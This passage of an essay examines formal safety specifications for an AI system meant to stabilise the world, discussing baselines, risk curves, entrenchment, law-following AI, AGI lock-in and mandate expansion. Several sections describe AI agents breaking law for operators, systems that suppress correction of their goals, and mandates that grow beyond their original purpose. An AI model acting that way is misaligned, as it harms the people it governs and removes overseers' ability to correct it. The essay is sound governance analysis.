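A specification can also lead people to sacrifice things it omits. Economists have shown that if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Suppose that a specification limits the chance of missing an illegal training run to 1 percent and doesn't mention privacy. Suppose also that inspecting chips misses 2 percent of illegal runs, while reading the private messages of every engineer in the industry misses half a percent. If these are the only two methods, the specification requires mass surveillance, although none of its clauses mentions it. A limit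 of 3 percent would have allowed either method.

The contract literature also studies who should decide matters the contract leaves open. One classic answer is the party whose decisions on those matters most affect the parties' joint profit. For a system that protects the world from dangerous AI, that party could easily be the deployer, so a rule for maximising profit is a poor rule for legitimate government. Another result is that the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next one, so even a temporary specification would strengthen the people it favours when the time came to replace it.

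This literature also weakens the critics' case a little. If parties can leave a gap on purpose and name somebody to fill it, whoever writes a specification can do the same, for example by requiring the system to stop and refer certain cases to a panel. Formal rules can leave some questions open, but the writer has to say exactly which cases are unclear enough to refer, which is difficult for cases nobody foresaw.

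Contracts also bind people who agreed to them, but nearly everyone affected by a worldwide specification would not have agreed to it. Dobbe and colleagues recommend that people affected by an AI system be able to leave it or be heard by those who run it. Nobody could leave a system that controlled the world's advanced chips, so being heard would matter even more.

### Baselines that favour what people already have

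The proposals' own wording shows how much can depend on the choice of baseline. In the 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann says a specification might, for example, cap the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", meaning what would have happened if the system had not acted. Ammann's programme is about infrastructure and software, where this is a natural way to judge whether a new controller makes things worse.

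Even a specification that only limits added harm can favor one group over another. Suppose a system allocates electricity during shortages, and under the existing policy a poor district has a 20 percent chance of a dangerous blackout each year while a rich district has a 2 percent chance. Another policy would give each district an 8 percent chance, lowering the poor district's risk by 12 points and raising the rich district's by 6. If the specification allows no district's risk to rise by more than one point, it rules out the fairer policy and permits the existing one, which adds no risk.

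The author could add the two districts' risks together instead, and the second policy would pass easily. But a policy that endangered a small district to give its neighbours a large benefit would also pass easily. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about when that is acceptable, and the author has to pick an answer before the verifier can start.

Davidad's guarantee that everyone keeps at least their previous standard of living raises a similar issue. Suppose one household lives on 100 units a year and another on 10. The guarantee protects the 100 as strictly as the 10. If the system creates 90 units of new wealth, the guarantee allows it to give them all to the poorer household, which makes the two equal, or all to the richer one, which then has 190. It does not allow the system to move 20 units from the richer household to the poorer one. A society could therefore become more equal through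 growth but not through redistribution. In a year when total wealth fell, nobody could meet the guarantee.

The specification must also set the date at which the "previous" standard of living is measured. If that date is when the system starts, and a government seized a family's land the year before, the family's baseline excludes the land and the new owner's includes it. Children born later have no previous standard of living. The specification might use their parents' instead, but the safety requirement would then preserve inequality from one generation to the next.

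It also matters whether the guarantee covers only the system's own actions or everything that happens. If a parliament votes for land reform, some landowners will be worse off. A system responsible only for its own actions need not intervene, but one that must ensure that no one ends up worse off has to either compensate the landowners or stop the reform. Davidad's 2022 design seems to use the narrower guarantee during its initial building period and the broader one afterwards.

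Starting from what people already have makes sense because a coalition of rival states is more likely to accept a system if none of them expects to lose by it, and davidad's plan depends on such a coalition. But protecting everyone's present position is a political choice, and people who think the present distribution is unjust have reason to reject it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a related point about economists' usual test of efficiency, which an outcome passes if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Applied to a perfect market, that test gives little weight to people who own little to begin with.

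The do-nothing baseline protected existing holdings in the electricity example, but it makes large changes look justified when doing nothing is very dangerous. If whoever writes the world model puts the chance of catastrophe without the system at 30 percent, then a system with a 10 percent chance of causing one looks like an improvement of 20 percentage points, even if it also imposes a great deal on everyone.

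### How much rarer a larger disaster should be

A specification's author might avoid these political questions by counting only deaths. Engineers in nuclear energy and aviation already do this with societal risk curves. F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, and a limit on F for every N describes how much risk society accepts. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such curves as a way for society to demand a clear level of safety.

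Compare two possible limits:

F(N) ≤ 0.1/N

F(N) ≤ 10/N²

Under the first, a disaster 100 times as large has to be 100 times as rare, and under the second, 10,000 times as rare. The table applies both to two imaginary systems and gives yearly frequencies.

| Deaths | System A | System B | Limit 0.1/N | Limit 10/N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
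| 10,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

System A exactly meets the first limit at all three accident sizes but fails the second, because its accidents that kill 10,000 or more are 100 times too frequent. System B meets the second limit but fails the first, because its smaller accidents are five times too frequent. The two limits are equal at 100 deaths, and the second is stricter above that point and looser below it.

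If accidents come only in these three sizes, System A kills about 0.29 people a year on average and System B about 0.59. Someone who prefers B accepts about twice as many deaths on average in exchange for a much smaller chance of a great disaster. That might be wise, since a disaster can destroy a whole community and the institutions that would have helped it recover. Someone who prefers A can answer that each life matters equally, whether the person dies alone or with thousands of others. The two can agree on every fact about both systems and still disagree about which limit to set, and a verifier will check a system against whichever limit it is given.

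The gap between the limits widens with the size of the disaster. For accidents that kill a million or more people, the first limit allows one in 10 million years and the second allows one in 100 billion years, several times the age of the universe. No world model of human affairs is likely to be reliable enough to show that a system meets the second limit, so a deployer bound by it could probably never switch the system on. Whether that outcome is safe depends on what happens without the system, so the choice of baseline matters here too.

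The author must also decide whose deaths to count together. If each of 200 countries allows a frequency of 0.1/N within its own borders, the worldwide frequency could reach 20/N, 200 times what the same limit would permit if it applied to the whole world.

ARIA's programme accepts, as the critics do, that people have to choose the curve and engineers cannot derive it. In 2024 the programme, which Ammann now directs, called for proposals on which processes and tools could best find out what curves society wants. It also sought bargaining methods for cases where people's goals and tolerance of risk cannot be reconciled. The call was for research and did not itself provide a procedure for choosing.

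### One speed limit, 52 programs

These examples may exaggerate the problem, since "harm" is an unusually vague word. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested the argument on a law that looks exact. Hartzog and Conti presented the results at a robotics and law conference at Stanford in April 2013 (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013).

The team put a sensor in a car and recorded its speed during a commute of about an hour. They asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would compare the car's speed with the limit and issue mock tickets. In *Can We Harness AI?*, Beyer (2023) describes the programmers as computer science students and gives the limit as 55 miles per hour.

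All of the programmers had numbers for the speed and the limit, yet according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the number of tickets their programs issued ranged from none at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The law did not define a single offence for the programmers. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver stays at 57 miles per hour for five minutes. A program that counts each reading as an offence issues 300 tickets. A program that counts the whole stretch as one offence issues a single ticket, and one that allows a margin of five miles per hour issues none. Each program's author could say that it enforces the speed limit. Legislators had no need to settle the question because it hardly arises when a police officer stops the car once. Automation raised it, and the programmers settled it without a vote or a hearing.

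The drive also exposed a fairness problem, because on hilly roads the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. Police usually allow drivers a few miles per hour over the limit, but a program does so only if somebody thought to include this allowance. Shay and colleagues concluded that people may need to exercise discretion after the fact even for very simple offences.

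The experiment is limited because the programmers were students with no legal training, they worked from one drive, and their tickets had no real consequences. A transport ministry would write more detailed instructions and compare several programs before using one. That would probably make the programs differ much less, but only because the ministry would have made the choices itself. The experiment shows how many choices a rule that looks complete can leave to programmers, but it can't show how much such choices matter in a specification that experts have argued over for years, or whether a legislature would be happy with the result.

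Replacing the students with AI would not remove the need to choose. The AI that Tolmach and Klaus described changed a statement's meaning while translating it, but people could see the mistake because they agreed on what the statement meant. There is no such agreement on whether to issue 300 tickets or one, so a reviewer would have to make that choice or accept the machine's.

### The reply that formal rules expose the choice

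Defenders of formal specification can accept nearly all of this and reply that informal rules also contain choices, which are harder to see. When police enforce a speed limit, for example, they catch only a fraction of speeding drivers, and the margin they allow varies from officer to officer. Davidad calls the informal ways in which people judge outcomes "buggy and inconsistent", because people disagree with one another and even contradict themselves across situations that ought to be equivalent. A programmer can encode a biased rule, as the speed-limit researchers acknowledged, but the program will at least apply it to everyone the same way.

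A committee of experts asked whether a system is "acceptably safe" might lean towards either risk curve without noticing. Once the limit is written down, anyone can ask why the exponent is 2 and how many more small accidents that choice allows. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for this kind of democratic oversight. They add that proofs could help rivals cooperate, since each side can check that a system meets the agreed specification with little need to trust the other. Some nuclear treaties succeeded largely because the parties could verify each other's conduct.

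Hildebrandt doesn't believe ordinary language is neutral, so this is a good answer only to people who do. On Hildebrandt's account, the text of a law is never enough to determine its meaning, and a judge who reads it one way has to give reasons for rejecting other readings. The disagreement is about when the choice happens and who can reopen it. A driver can tell a judge that the hill was steep, and the judge can decide that the law was never meant to punish this, but if the margin is coded, the driver has to persuade whoever controls the code.

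The choices in a specification are also easier for some people to see than for others. Dobbe and colleagues suggest that designers ask what kinds of dissent their model will shut out, and for whom that would matter. Suppose a village objects to a data centre because it would stand on a burial ground. If the world model represents land only by its price and electricity supply, the villagers cannot state their objection in the language of the specification. They could read every line without finding an error, because the specification leaves out what they care about. Dobbe and colleagues would keep open the option of not building the system when such disagreements persist.

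Hildebrandt proposes building legal protection into automated systems. In this proposal, people should have the right to appeal, to a meaningful explanation of how the system decides, and to a legal justification from those who use it, and an independent court should enforce these rights. Hildebrandt stresses that explaining the software does not justify the decision. A safety proof is this kind of explanation. It can show a laboratory that refusing its licence followed from the rule, but the laboratory may want to know why the rule is fair.

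Hildebrandt expects that many people would challenge coded decisions, making the systems less efficient, and that legislatures might respond by restricting the right to appeal. An operator who believes that delay could cause a catastrophe would have an even stronger reason to restrict appeals.

Still, the remedy implies that writing a rule in formal logic doesn't by itself entrench it. A rule becomes entrenched when a system acts on it and nobody outside can change the result. The critics are right that every specification settles something, but the amount varies enormously. A worldwide rule about who may train large models settles far more than a proof that a factory makes only protective masks, even if both fit on one page.

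The licence gate could also leave room for review. If it wrongly refuses a training run, a court can order it to allow the run the next month, and the main loss is time, but no court can undo the damage from a catastrophic run that it wrongly allows. A cautious author could therefore let the gate refuse runs at once and still give every refused laboratory a hearing. The danger is that the court makes mistakes or yields to pressure, and some people would rather keep certain safety rules out of its reach.

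## The case for making some rules hard to change

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. People who favour it point out that a court, legislature or company board that can overrule a safety system can also be bribed, frightened or packed with the government's friends. Their case requires only that someone who holds power later may be worse than the people who first wrote the rule, or more tempted to misuse that power, even if those first writers weren't unusually wise.

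Suppose a coalition of states adopts the licence rule for large training runs, with a promise that every member's laboratories will get licences on equal terms. If the deployer can edit the list at will, the promise protects the other members only as long as the deployer chooses to keep it. The power to rewrite the rule can do damage even if the deployer never uses it, because a member that fears betrayal has to prepare for it. That member might build a hidden data centre, which is what the coalition most wants to prevent.

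A rule can also lapse too soon, and the danger may then return in a worse form. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a model of a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed a giant data centre at the start of a ten-year ban would need about one 59,000th of the computing power at the end. Progress would probably slow under a ban, since researchers find better methods partly by training large models. Even so, the dangerous system might be far cheaper to build once the ban ended. The ban would only have postponed the danger unless people had used the ten years to make such systems safe or to strengthen their defences.

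The same arithmetic counts against entrenching the whole rule. Suppose that a dangerous model takes nine times the size limit T to train today. In two years it would take only T, and the gate would let it through even though the proof was still valid. If nobody could lower T, the rule would remain in force but no longer protect anyone.

A defender of entrenchment has to choose what to entrench. An entrenched outcome fixes a state of affairs, such as each country's share of the world's computing power. An entrenched prohibition forbids an act, such as using AI to overpower another country, whatever else people decide. An entrenched procedure fixes how people make later decisions but not what they decide. For example, it might require a public hearing before anyone changes T.

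### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to entrench anything for long. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the earth but may not pass it on burdened with obligations.

Jefferson used a French table of deaths to work out how long a generation's authority lasts. He calculated that half of the people over 21 alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, he argued, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law are gone, and enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He applied the rule to constitutions, ordinary laws and public debts.

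Jefferson argued that an expiry date is more useful to the living than the power to repeal laws they dislike. His reasons were that the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, and every proposal has to get past various checks. A bad law can therefore survive long after most people have turned against it, whereas a law with an end date expires without anyone having to repeal it.

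In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the idea was great but did not suit human affairs. A constitution that kept expiring would never gain the respect that comes with age. Factions would form around each renewal, and a late renewal could leave the country without a government. Some debts also benefit later generations. If one generation borrows to repel an invasion, its grandchildren benefit and can fairly help repay the debt, which may take more than 19 years. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would expire with them. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted to keep the old arrangement would fight those who wanted a new one.

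Madison also used Jefferson's own evidence against him, arguing that if obstruction makes a bad law hard to repeal, it makes a good one equally hard to renew. Suppose nearly everyone wants a safety rule, but obstruction defeats one renewal in twenty. Over ten renewals, the chance of at least one lapse is about 40 percent. Inertia favors whatever happens by default, so the choice between permanence and expiry depends on whether it would be worse to keep a bad rule or lose a good one. A lapsed tax costs the treasury some revenue until legislators restore it, but a single lapse in a rule against catastrophic AI could do irreversible harm. But if the rule has become a tool of oppression, Jefferson's argument for expiry is as strong as ever.

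Madison justified old laws by tacit assent, the idea that people accept a law if they don't object to it. But silence is evidence of consent only where objecting might achieve something, so it would be little evidence under a system that would enforce the rule however many people protested. Madison did not want the dead to have unlimited power over the living. He wrote that he would be glad if Congress adopted Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens, though he did not expect it to.

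### Ulysses and the other people on the ship

Twentieth-century political theorists discussed the same question as one of precommitment, which means deliberately limiting one's own later choices. Jon Elster made the standard example famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. A constitution might work the same way, with people adopting it while calm to limit what they can do in a later panic. By this reasoning, a government could bind itself now so that it could not switch off its AI safety limits during a war scare.

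In a 1988 essay on precommitment and democracy, Stephen Holmes added that constraints can give people new abilities. The rules of grammar make it possible to say things, and settled election rules let people make decisions without first fighting over how to make them. Holmes sided with Madison because a generation that had to rebuild its institutions from nothing would have less time and freedom to pursue its own aims. This is a strong argument for entrenching procedures, but it gives much less support to entrenching an outcome, such as a fixed division of the world's chips.

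Elster came to accept a weakness in the comparison with Ulysses. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he concluded that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, not themselves. Jeremy Waldron objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that citizens who later want to change a rule are not bewitched, as Ulysses was, and may simply disagree with the people who wrote it. He imagined a woman, torn between faith and doubt, who locks away her theology books in a moment of belief and gives a friend the key. If she later asks for the key and the friend refuses, the friend is siding with her earlier belief on a question she has not settled.

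Extinction is about as close as politics gets to the rocks Ulysses wanted to avoid, since hardly anyone will come to want it. But people will go on disagreeing about T, the harm baseline and the tolerable level of risk, and Waldron's objection applies fully to those. Entrenching a whole specification because everyone wants to survive would also entrench many disputed choices.

### Guarantees that a rival can believe

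Rivals have the most reason to want a promise that nobody can withdraw. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States has far more powerful AI than any other country. Other governments might fear that it would use this advantage to end their existence as states, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", and might start a war to prevent it. The United States would then have a selfish reason to limit its own power in a way it couldn't reverse.

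An ordinary promise not to overpower a rival works badly because it has to hold after the balance of power has changed. Suppose the United States would lose 100 in trade and reputation by breaking the promise, and would gain 40 by overpowering the rival. The promise is believable today, but if AI later raises the gain to 400, it won't be, and the rival can foresee this. Spending money now to prove good intentions doesn't help much, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word. An aggressive government would spend it too, then wait for the gain to rise. Even if today's leaders are sincere, others will replace them, and overwhelming power may change the ones who stay.

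Patell and Guest therefore discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible, whatever later leaders wanted. A state could build AI that lacks the abilities needed for trampling, or AI that refuses to use them even when its operator orders it to. The second kind would place a limit on the deployer that the deployer cannot remove, which the licence gate does not do.

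But an AI that refuses to help with conquest might still help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Patell and Guest suggest that each system should assist with AI development only if the next one carries the same guarantee, including the condition about successors. If every handover preserved the guarantee, it could outlast everyone who agreed to it. This is demanding, because small risks compound. If each handover had a 99 percent chance of preserving the guarantee, its chance of surviving 50 handovers would be only about 61 percent.

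There are more immediate obstacles. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A rival would also have to be sure that the owner had no secret second system without the guarantee. A formal proof might one day help with the first problem, but a proof about one system cannot rule out the existence of another. An AI that helps only with peaceful research may still produce discoveries that an army can use.

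Patell and Guest also warn that a method for locking in respect for sovereignty could also lock in malicious or badly chosen principles. It would probably involve suppressing people's ability to correct an AI's goals, which many researchers regard as a basic protection against accidents. For the near term, they sketch a milder approach in which the government could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI should behave, with a public process for changing them and audits if anyone removes the guarantee. Later leaders could still withdraw the guarantee, but rivals would have a better chance of noticing.

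A rival may not need a permanent guarantee. One that lasts until the rival catches up, or until the two sides agree on a new international order, might be enough. But an aggressive state could wait out any fixed term. Patell and Guest give the example of an escrow, in which the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. If it got the assets back on a known date, it could attack the day after. They suggest keeping American AI chips indefinitely in another country, which could seize or destroy them, while the United States kept using them remotely.

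The proposed binding rule is a narrow prohibition. But if it lasted for centuries, it would begin to look like a way of fixing an outcome, because it would protect the states that happened to exist when it began. Some of those states may have governments that their own people would like outside help to remove.

### AI that refuses its own deployer

A guarantee to foreign governments does not protect the people whom the deployer already rules. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that a head of state who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse to take part. If AI agents replace them and obey only their operator, that protection disappears. The paper calls such agents "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so benefits their operator enough to justify the risk. Fear of prison may deter an official,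 but an AI henchman considers only the legal risk to its operator.

In one example, a warden in an American prison forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's daily medicine, as a warning to others, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. But if an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing in a state with strong legal immunity, the prisoner has nobody to sue. The agent is not a legal person, the state is immune, and the medical staff did not know the note was false.

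O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, and that anyone who wants to use agents in high-stakes work such as government first have to show that the agents follow the law. A law-following agent serves its operator loyally but refuses illegal orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, likewise want governments to verify that agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to".

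O'Keefe and colleagues would make an AI agent's disposition to obey the law hard to change, while legislatures and courts would still decide what the law requires. They reject the older idea of coding a few fixed statutes into a machine, because current AI can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the relevant laws, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. If a legislature repealed a statute, the agents would stop applying it. The proposal therefore entrenches a procedure rather than particular laws. It also meets part of Hildebrandt's complaint about code, since the rules can keep words such as "reasonable" and courts can still make the final decision on what they mean.

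No one has a formal definition of obeying the constitution that a verifier could check, so trust in a law-following agent would have to rest on testing and legal oversight. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods often fail, and they leave open which laws an agent should follow and how much legal risk it may take. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) still describe law-following AI as only a "plausibly desirable" form of AI in the collection *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

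O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that the law permits some immoral acts and sometimes requires them. A law-following agent would resist a president who ignored parliament, but a president who controlled parliament could have it legalise the abuse first. Following the law is also a harder rule to apply to a system that polices AI everywhere, because there is no world legislature to write or repeal its laws, and an order that is legal in one member of a coalition may be a crime in another.

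### How AI could keep a rule in force

Entrenched rules have always depended on people, who eventually die and who forget, reinterpret and disobey them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all of these limits. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and argues that an institution built on it could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

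The argument begins with how past regimes ended. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich after 12 years. Other regimes changed when a leader died and a successor had different ideas, when new technology spread new values, or when soldiers stood aside during a revolt. A world government would face no foreign armies, and AI officials and soldiers would not age or change sides.

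The rule itself would also be easier to preserve. Readers of the Bible cannot ask its authors about a technology invented last year. An AGI institution could store a whole artificial mind that had learned its founders' purposes in detail, and start a fresh copy whenever a new case arose. Keeping several copies would protect against damage. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of error, a majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, this falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the copies were on different continents, a local disaster would not destroy them all.

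The harder problem is that an AI has to keep learning to act well, and its values may shift as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting working systems to a version the institution has tested. Less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, several fresh copies could review the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces would also have the resources to monitor anyone who might build a competitor.

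Finnveden and colleagues consider the feasibility claims about storage and defence solid. They are less certain that developers can give AI the intended goals and prevent every kind of drift. But they note that a dominant institution would have an easier task than today's companies, because it could ban its competitors and spend as long as it liked on expensive checks.

This machinery works the same way whether the rule is good or bad. Finnveden and colleagues say such a system could preserve democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, or the wishes of a particular group of people. Error correction would restore the founders' mistakes along with their insights. A stored mind, unlike code, could apply a vague word to a new case, but it would decide as its founders would have, and later generations would have no say. An institution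 that feared drift enough could even stop other people from investigating philosophical ideas that might change its values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe some of the political consequences. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep using it to replace its AI workforce. Two countries could build "treaty bots" to enforce an agreement, and the bots might keep enforcing it after both countries regretted it. If a world government adopted a constitution, there would be no competing states to pressure the government, and the constitution could last for an extremely long time. Each of these commitments would be believable because nobody could change it, which also means nobody could correct it.

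### Choosing what to bind

The lock-in literature includes arguments for some entrenchment. Finnveden and colleagues think that people might want to secure some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to stop someone else from locking in bad values. They think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all sources of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This is mainly a case for entrenching procedures, with a few prohibitions to protect them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to negotiate power-sharing agreements before AI advances too fast for institutions to keep up. They also want data centres spread across democratic countries. That is closer to fixing an outcome, but its purpose is to stop any one party from deciding everything.

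Davidad's guarantee that everyone keeps at least their previous standard of living is a clearer example of an outcome. Outcomes are the hardest of the three to defend for the long term, because they commit later generations to a distribution they had no part in choosing. A prohibition can have the same effect. If one country already has a very powerful model when a permanent ban on large training runs begins, the ban could make its lead permanent by preventing rivals from building an equal one.

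Entrenching procedures leaves the most decisions open, and it avoids the problem of a fixed T because people can lower the limit as training gets cheaper. In the licence rule, it is probably best to entrench a requirement that no single party may change T or the list of permitted runs alone, rather than entrenching T or the list itself. That would protect the rivals who gave up their own projects in return for the promise of equal treatment. The requirement would still need an enforcer strong enough to stop any government or company that tried to get round it, and an enforcer with that much power might use it for other purposes.

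## Whether a mandate to stabilise the world would expand

A system that only had to avoid causing harm could meet its specification by staying switched off. Ending the acute risk period takes action, so the proposals also give the system a mandate, meaning a task and the powers to carry it out. Kolly and Segerie explain that most of the goals in davidad's design are prohibitions, but some describe the "pivotal process", a change in the world large enough to end the danger. Their examples are nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot, although the chatbot fits poorly with davidad's later wish to keep powerful AI from influencing people's minds. An agenda-setting AI service would help the stakeholders choose a pivotal process.

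A mandate to stop anyone from building a catastrophic AI requires more of a system as the world becomes more dangerous, unlike a ban on releasing viruses. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to build a given model falls threefold each year. At that rate, the licence gate's limit T would have to fall to T/243 in five years to keep blocking the same models. If 20 projects exceed T today, and the number rises in proportion as the limit falls, about 4,900 projects would then need the deployer's permission, even though nobody had enlarged the system's purpose.

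### Four routes of expansion

The most visible way to expand a mandate is formal amendment, in which whoever has the right to amend the specification φ rewrites it. For example, they might extend the licence rule from training large models to running them. The gate would then have to measure a new kind of computation, so the old certificate would no longer apply and the deployer would need a new proof.

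Edits to lists and thresholds, such as lowering T to T/243, need no new proof.

Changes to the world model can alter what a term covers while the specification's wording stays the same. Suppose two universities each train a model of size 0.6T and exchange data during training. To stop developers from splitting large runs, the modellers add the concept of a "distributed run", which counts linked computations as one. The universities' runs now count as a single run of 1.2T and need a licence. Davidad foresaw the technical side of this, writing that stakeholders' preferences would need to be "rebased" (a programmers' term for carrying old edits over to a new version) whenever the model beneath them changed.

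A new definition in the world model requires a new proof, since the old one holds only for the old model. The existing certificate survives a deletion, however, because a guarantee that covers every model in a set also covers any smaller set drawn from it. But a deletion can also let other policies qualify. For example, one of ten models might predict that cutting off a country's data centres without warning would start a war. A policy of sudden cut-offs would fail the test because of that one model. If someone deletes the model as far-fetched, the policy may pass, even though the specification still forbids starting wars.

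Finally, a mandate could expand if its original aim is used to justify new tasks. Suppose the mandate is to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI below 1 percent. The system begins by guarding data centres. Smugglers respond by making their own chips, so the system starts to inspect factories, and later it tracks the engineers who know how to build them. If the deployer had certified only the gate, each new task would need a new system and a new proof. But if it had certified a planner that may take any action consistent with φ, the original certificate would cover all of them. Davidad's design is closer to the planner, because its top-level policy writes goals for narrower agents and has them trained.

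The design also contains some limits on this kind of growth. Kolly and Segerie mention restricting an agent to one part of its environment or one role, and requiring several policies to agree before anything happens. A reader who summarised davidad's post described a stricter condition, under which a policy puts two strawberries on a plate and "has no other high-level effect". That condition would work for strawberries, but preventing everyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI is itself an enormous high-level effect, so whoever writes the specification would have to decide which of its consequences count as part of the task.

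### Sixty words and at least 22 countries

On 14 September 2001, three days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, the US Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF). Its 60-word operative sentence allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did, to prevent further terrorism by them. The sentence names no group or country, and the law has no expiry date. Goldsmith (2026) writes in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* that many members of Congress believed they were authorising force only against those with an actual connection to the attacks.

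The law later covered groups without such a connection, and a Congressional Research Service memo lays out the reasoning. Al-Qaeda carried out the attacks, and the law of armed conflict allows a state to target armed groups that fight alongside its enemy. The AUMF therefore also covers al-Qaeda's "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in it. In 2004 the government counted al-Qaeda in Iraq as a target, and the Islamic State (ISIS) grew out of that group. Each step is at least arguable, but together they extended the law to an organisation that had publicly broken with al-Qaeda.

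The government's *Annual 1264 Report on Legal and Policy Framework* listed the covered groups as al-Qaeda, the Taliban, their affiliates in Afghanistan, al-Shabaab, ISIS, and al-Qaeda's branches in the Arabian Peninsula, North Africa and Syria. American forces attacked all of them except the North African branch during 2019. *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026) cites a 2021 Brown University count of at least 22 countries where presidents had acted under the law.

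This growth came almost entirely through lists of covered groups and the interpretation of terms, rather than formal amendment. *Justice Breyer and the AUMF* (Vladeck, 2024) points out that Congress left the original text unchanged while presidents of both parties applied it to groups ever further from al-Qaeda. According to the International Crisis Group, the Bush administration developed broad theories of who was covered while defending its detentions at Guantánamo Bay, and the Obama administration then borrowed them for Yemen and Somalia. In 2013 the list of associated forces was secret. A Pentagon spokesperson, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said that publishing it would give the groups credibility.

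The AUMF remained in force in September 2026, and a bill to repeal it had stalled in the House of Representatives. But its expansion has had limits. The government's lawyers held that calling a group terrorist does not bring it within the law's scope. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) records "No change" to that scope during 2025.

Those limits did not keep the country out of other conflicts. In 2025 the president ordered strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, on the Houthis in Yemen and on alleged drug traffickers at sea, and the White House cited his powers as commander in chief under Article II of the Constitution for all of them. Its report gives two legal bases for the same strikes in Nigeria, Article II in the opening summary and the AUMF further on. Goldsmith thinks the AUMF matters less today partly because presidents have built such substitutes. Dixon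 (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, objects that successive administrations have stretched it beyond any reasonable interpretation, which can be true even if Goldsmith is right. Like a president relying on Article II, a deployer with other sources of power could keep its verified system strictly within the mandate and use an unverified system for everything else.

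Courts and Congress have also cut such powers back. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that an American citizen held as an enemy combatant must be able to contest the detention before a neutral decision-maker. Two years later it ruled 5–3 that the president's military tribunals at Guantánamo were unlawful. These decisions limited what the government could do to prisoners, but not which groups it could attack. In December 2025 Congress repealed two separate authorisations for war against Iraq, from 1991 and 2002. So legislators can withdraw a mandate, though the 1991 law stayed in force for more than three decades after its six-week war ended.

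### Peacekeepers with 209 tasks

United Nations peacekeeping mandates usually expand publicly, because the Security Council votes on each mission's tasks and regularly revises them. Since 2004 the Council has put the word "stabilization" in the names of four missions, in Haiti, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mali and the Central African Republic.

The operation in Congo began in 1999 with up to 90 military liaison officers, who kept in touch with the parties to a ceasefire. When the Council turned it into a stabilisation mission in 2010, it authorised 19,815 soldiers. In 2013 the Council added a brigade of about 3,000 to fight armed groups, "on an exceptional basis and without creating a precedent", and it was still renewing the brigade ten years later. The mission in South Sudan has a similar role but a different title. In March 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council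 that this mission could not possibly carry out its 209 mandated tasks, and asked members to stop writing mandates that looked like Christmas trees.

Some of the 209 are variations on one another. In a 2022 dataset, Di Salvatore, Lundgren, Oksamytna and Smidt classified the mandates of 27 UN missions in Africa between 1991 and 2017 using 41 distinct tasks, from disarming fighters to helping with elections.

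An independent panel that reviewed UN peace operations in 2015 attributed part of the growth to drafters copying standard passages from one mission's mandate into another's, whether or not they suited the country. Kseniya Oksamytna's *Advocacy and Change in International Organizations* (2023) traces several tasks, including the protection of civilians, to campaigns by people inside and outside the UN. The Council's incentives probably encourage both. A government can ask for a paragraph on elections and create almost no work for itself, because the mission has to carry it out, but any government that wants to delete the paragraph has to explain why elections no longer matter.

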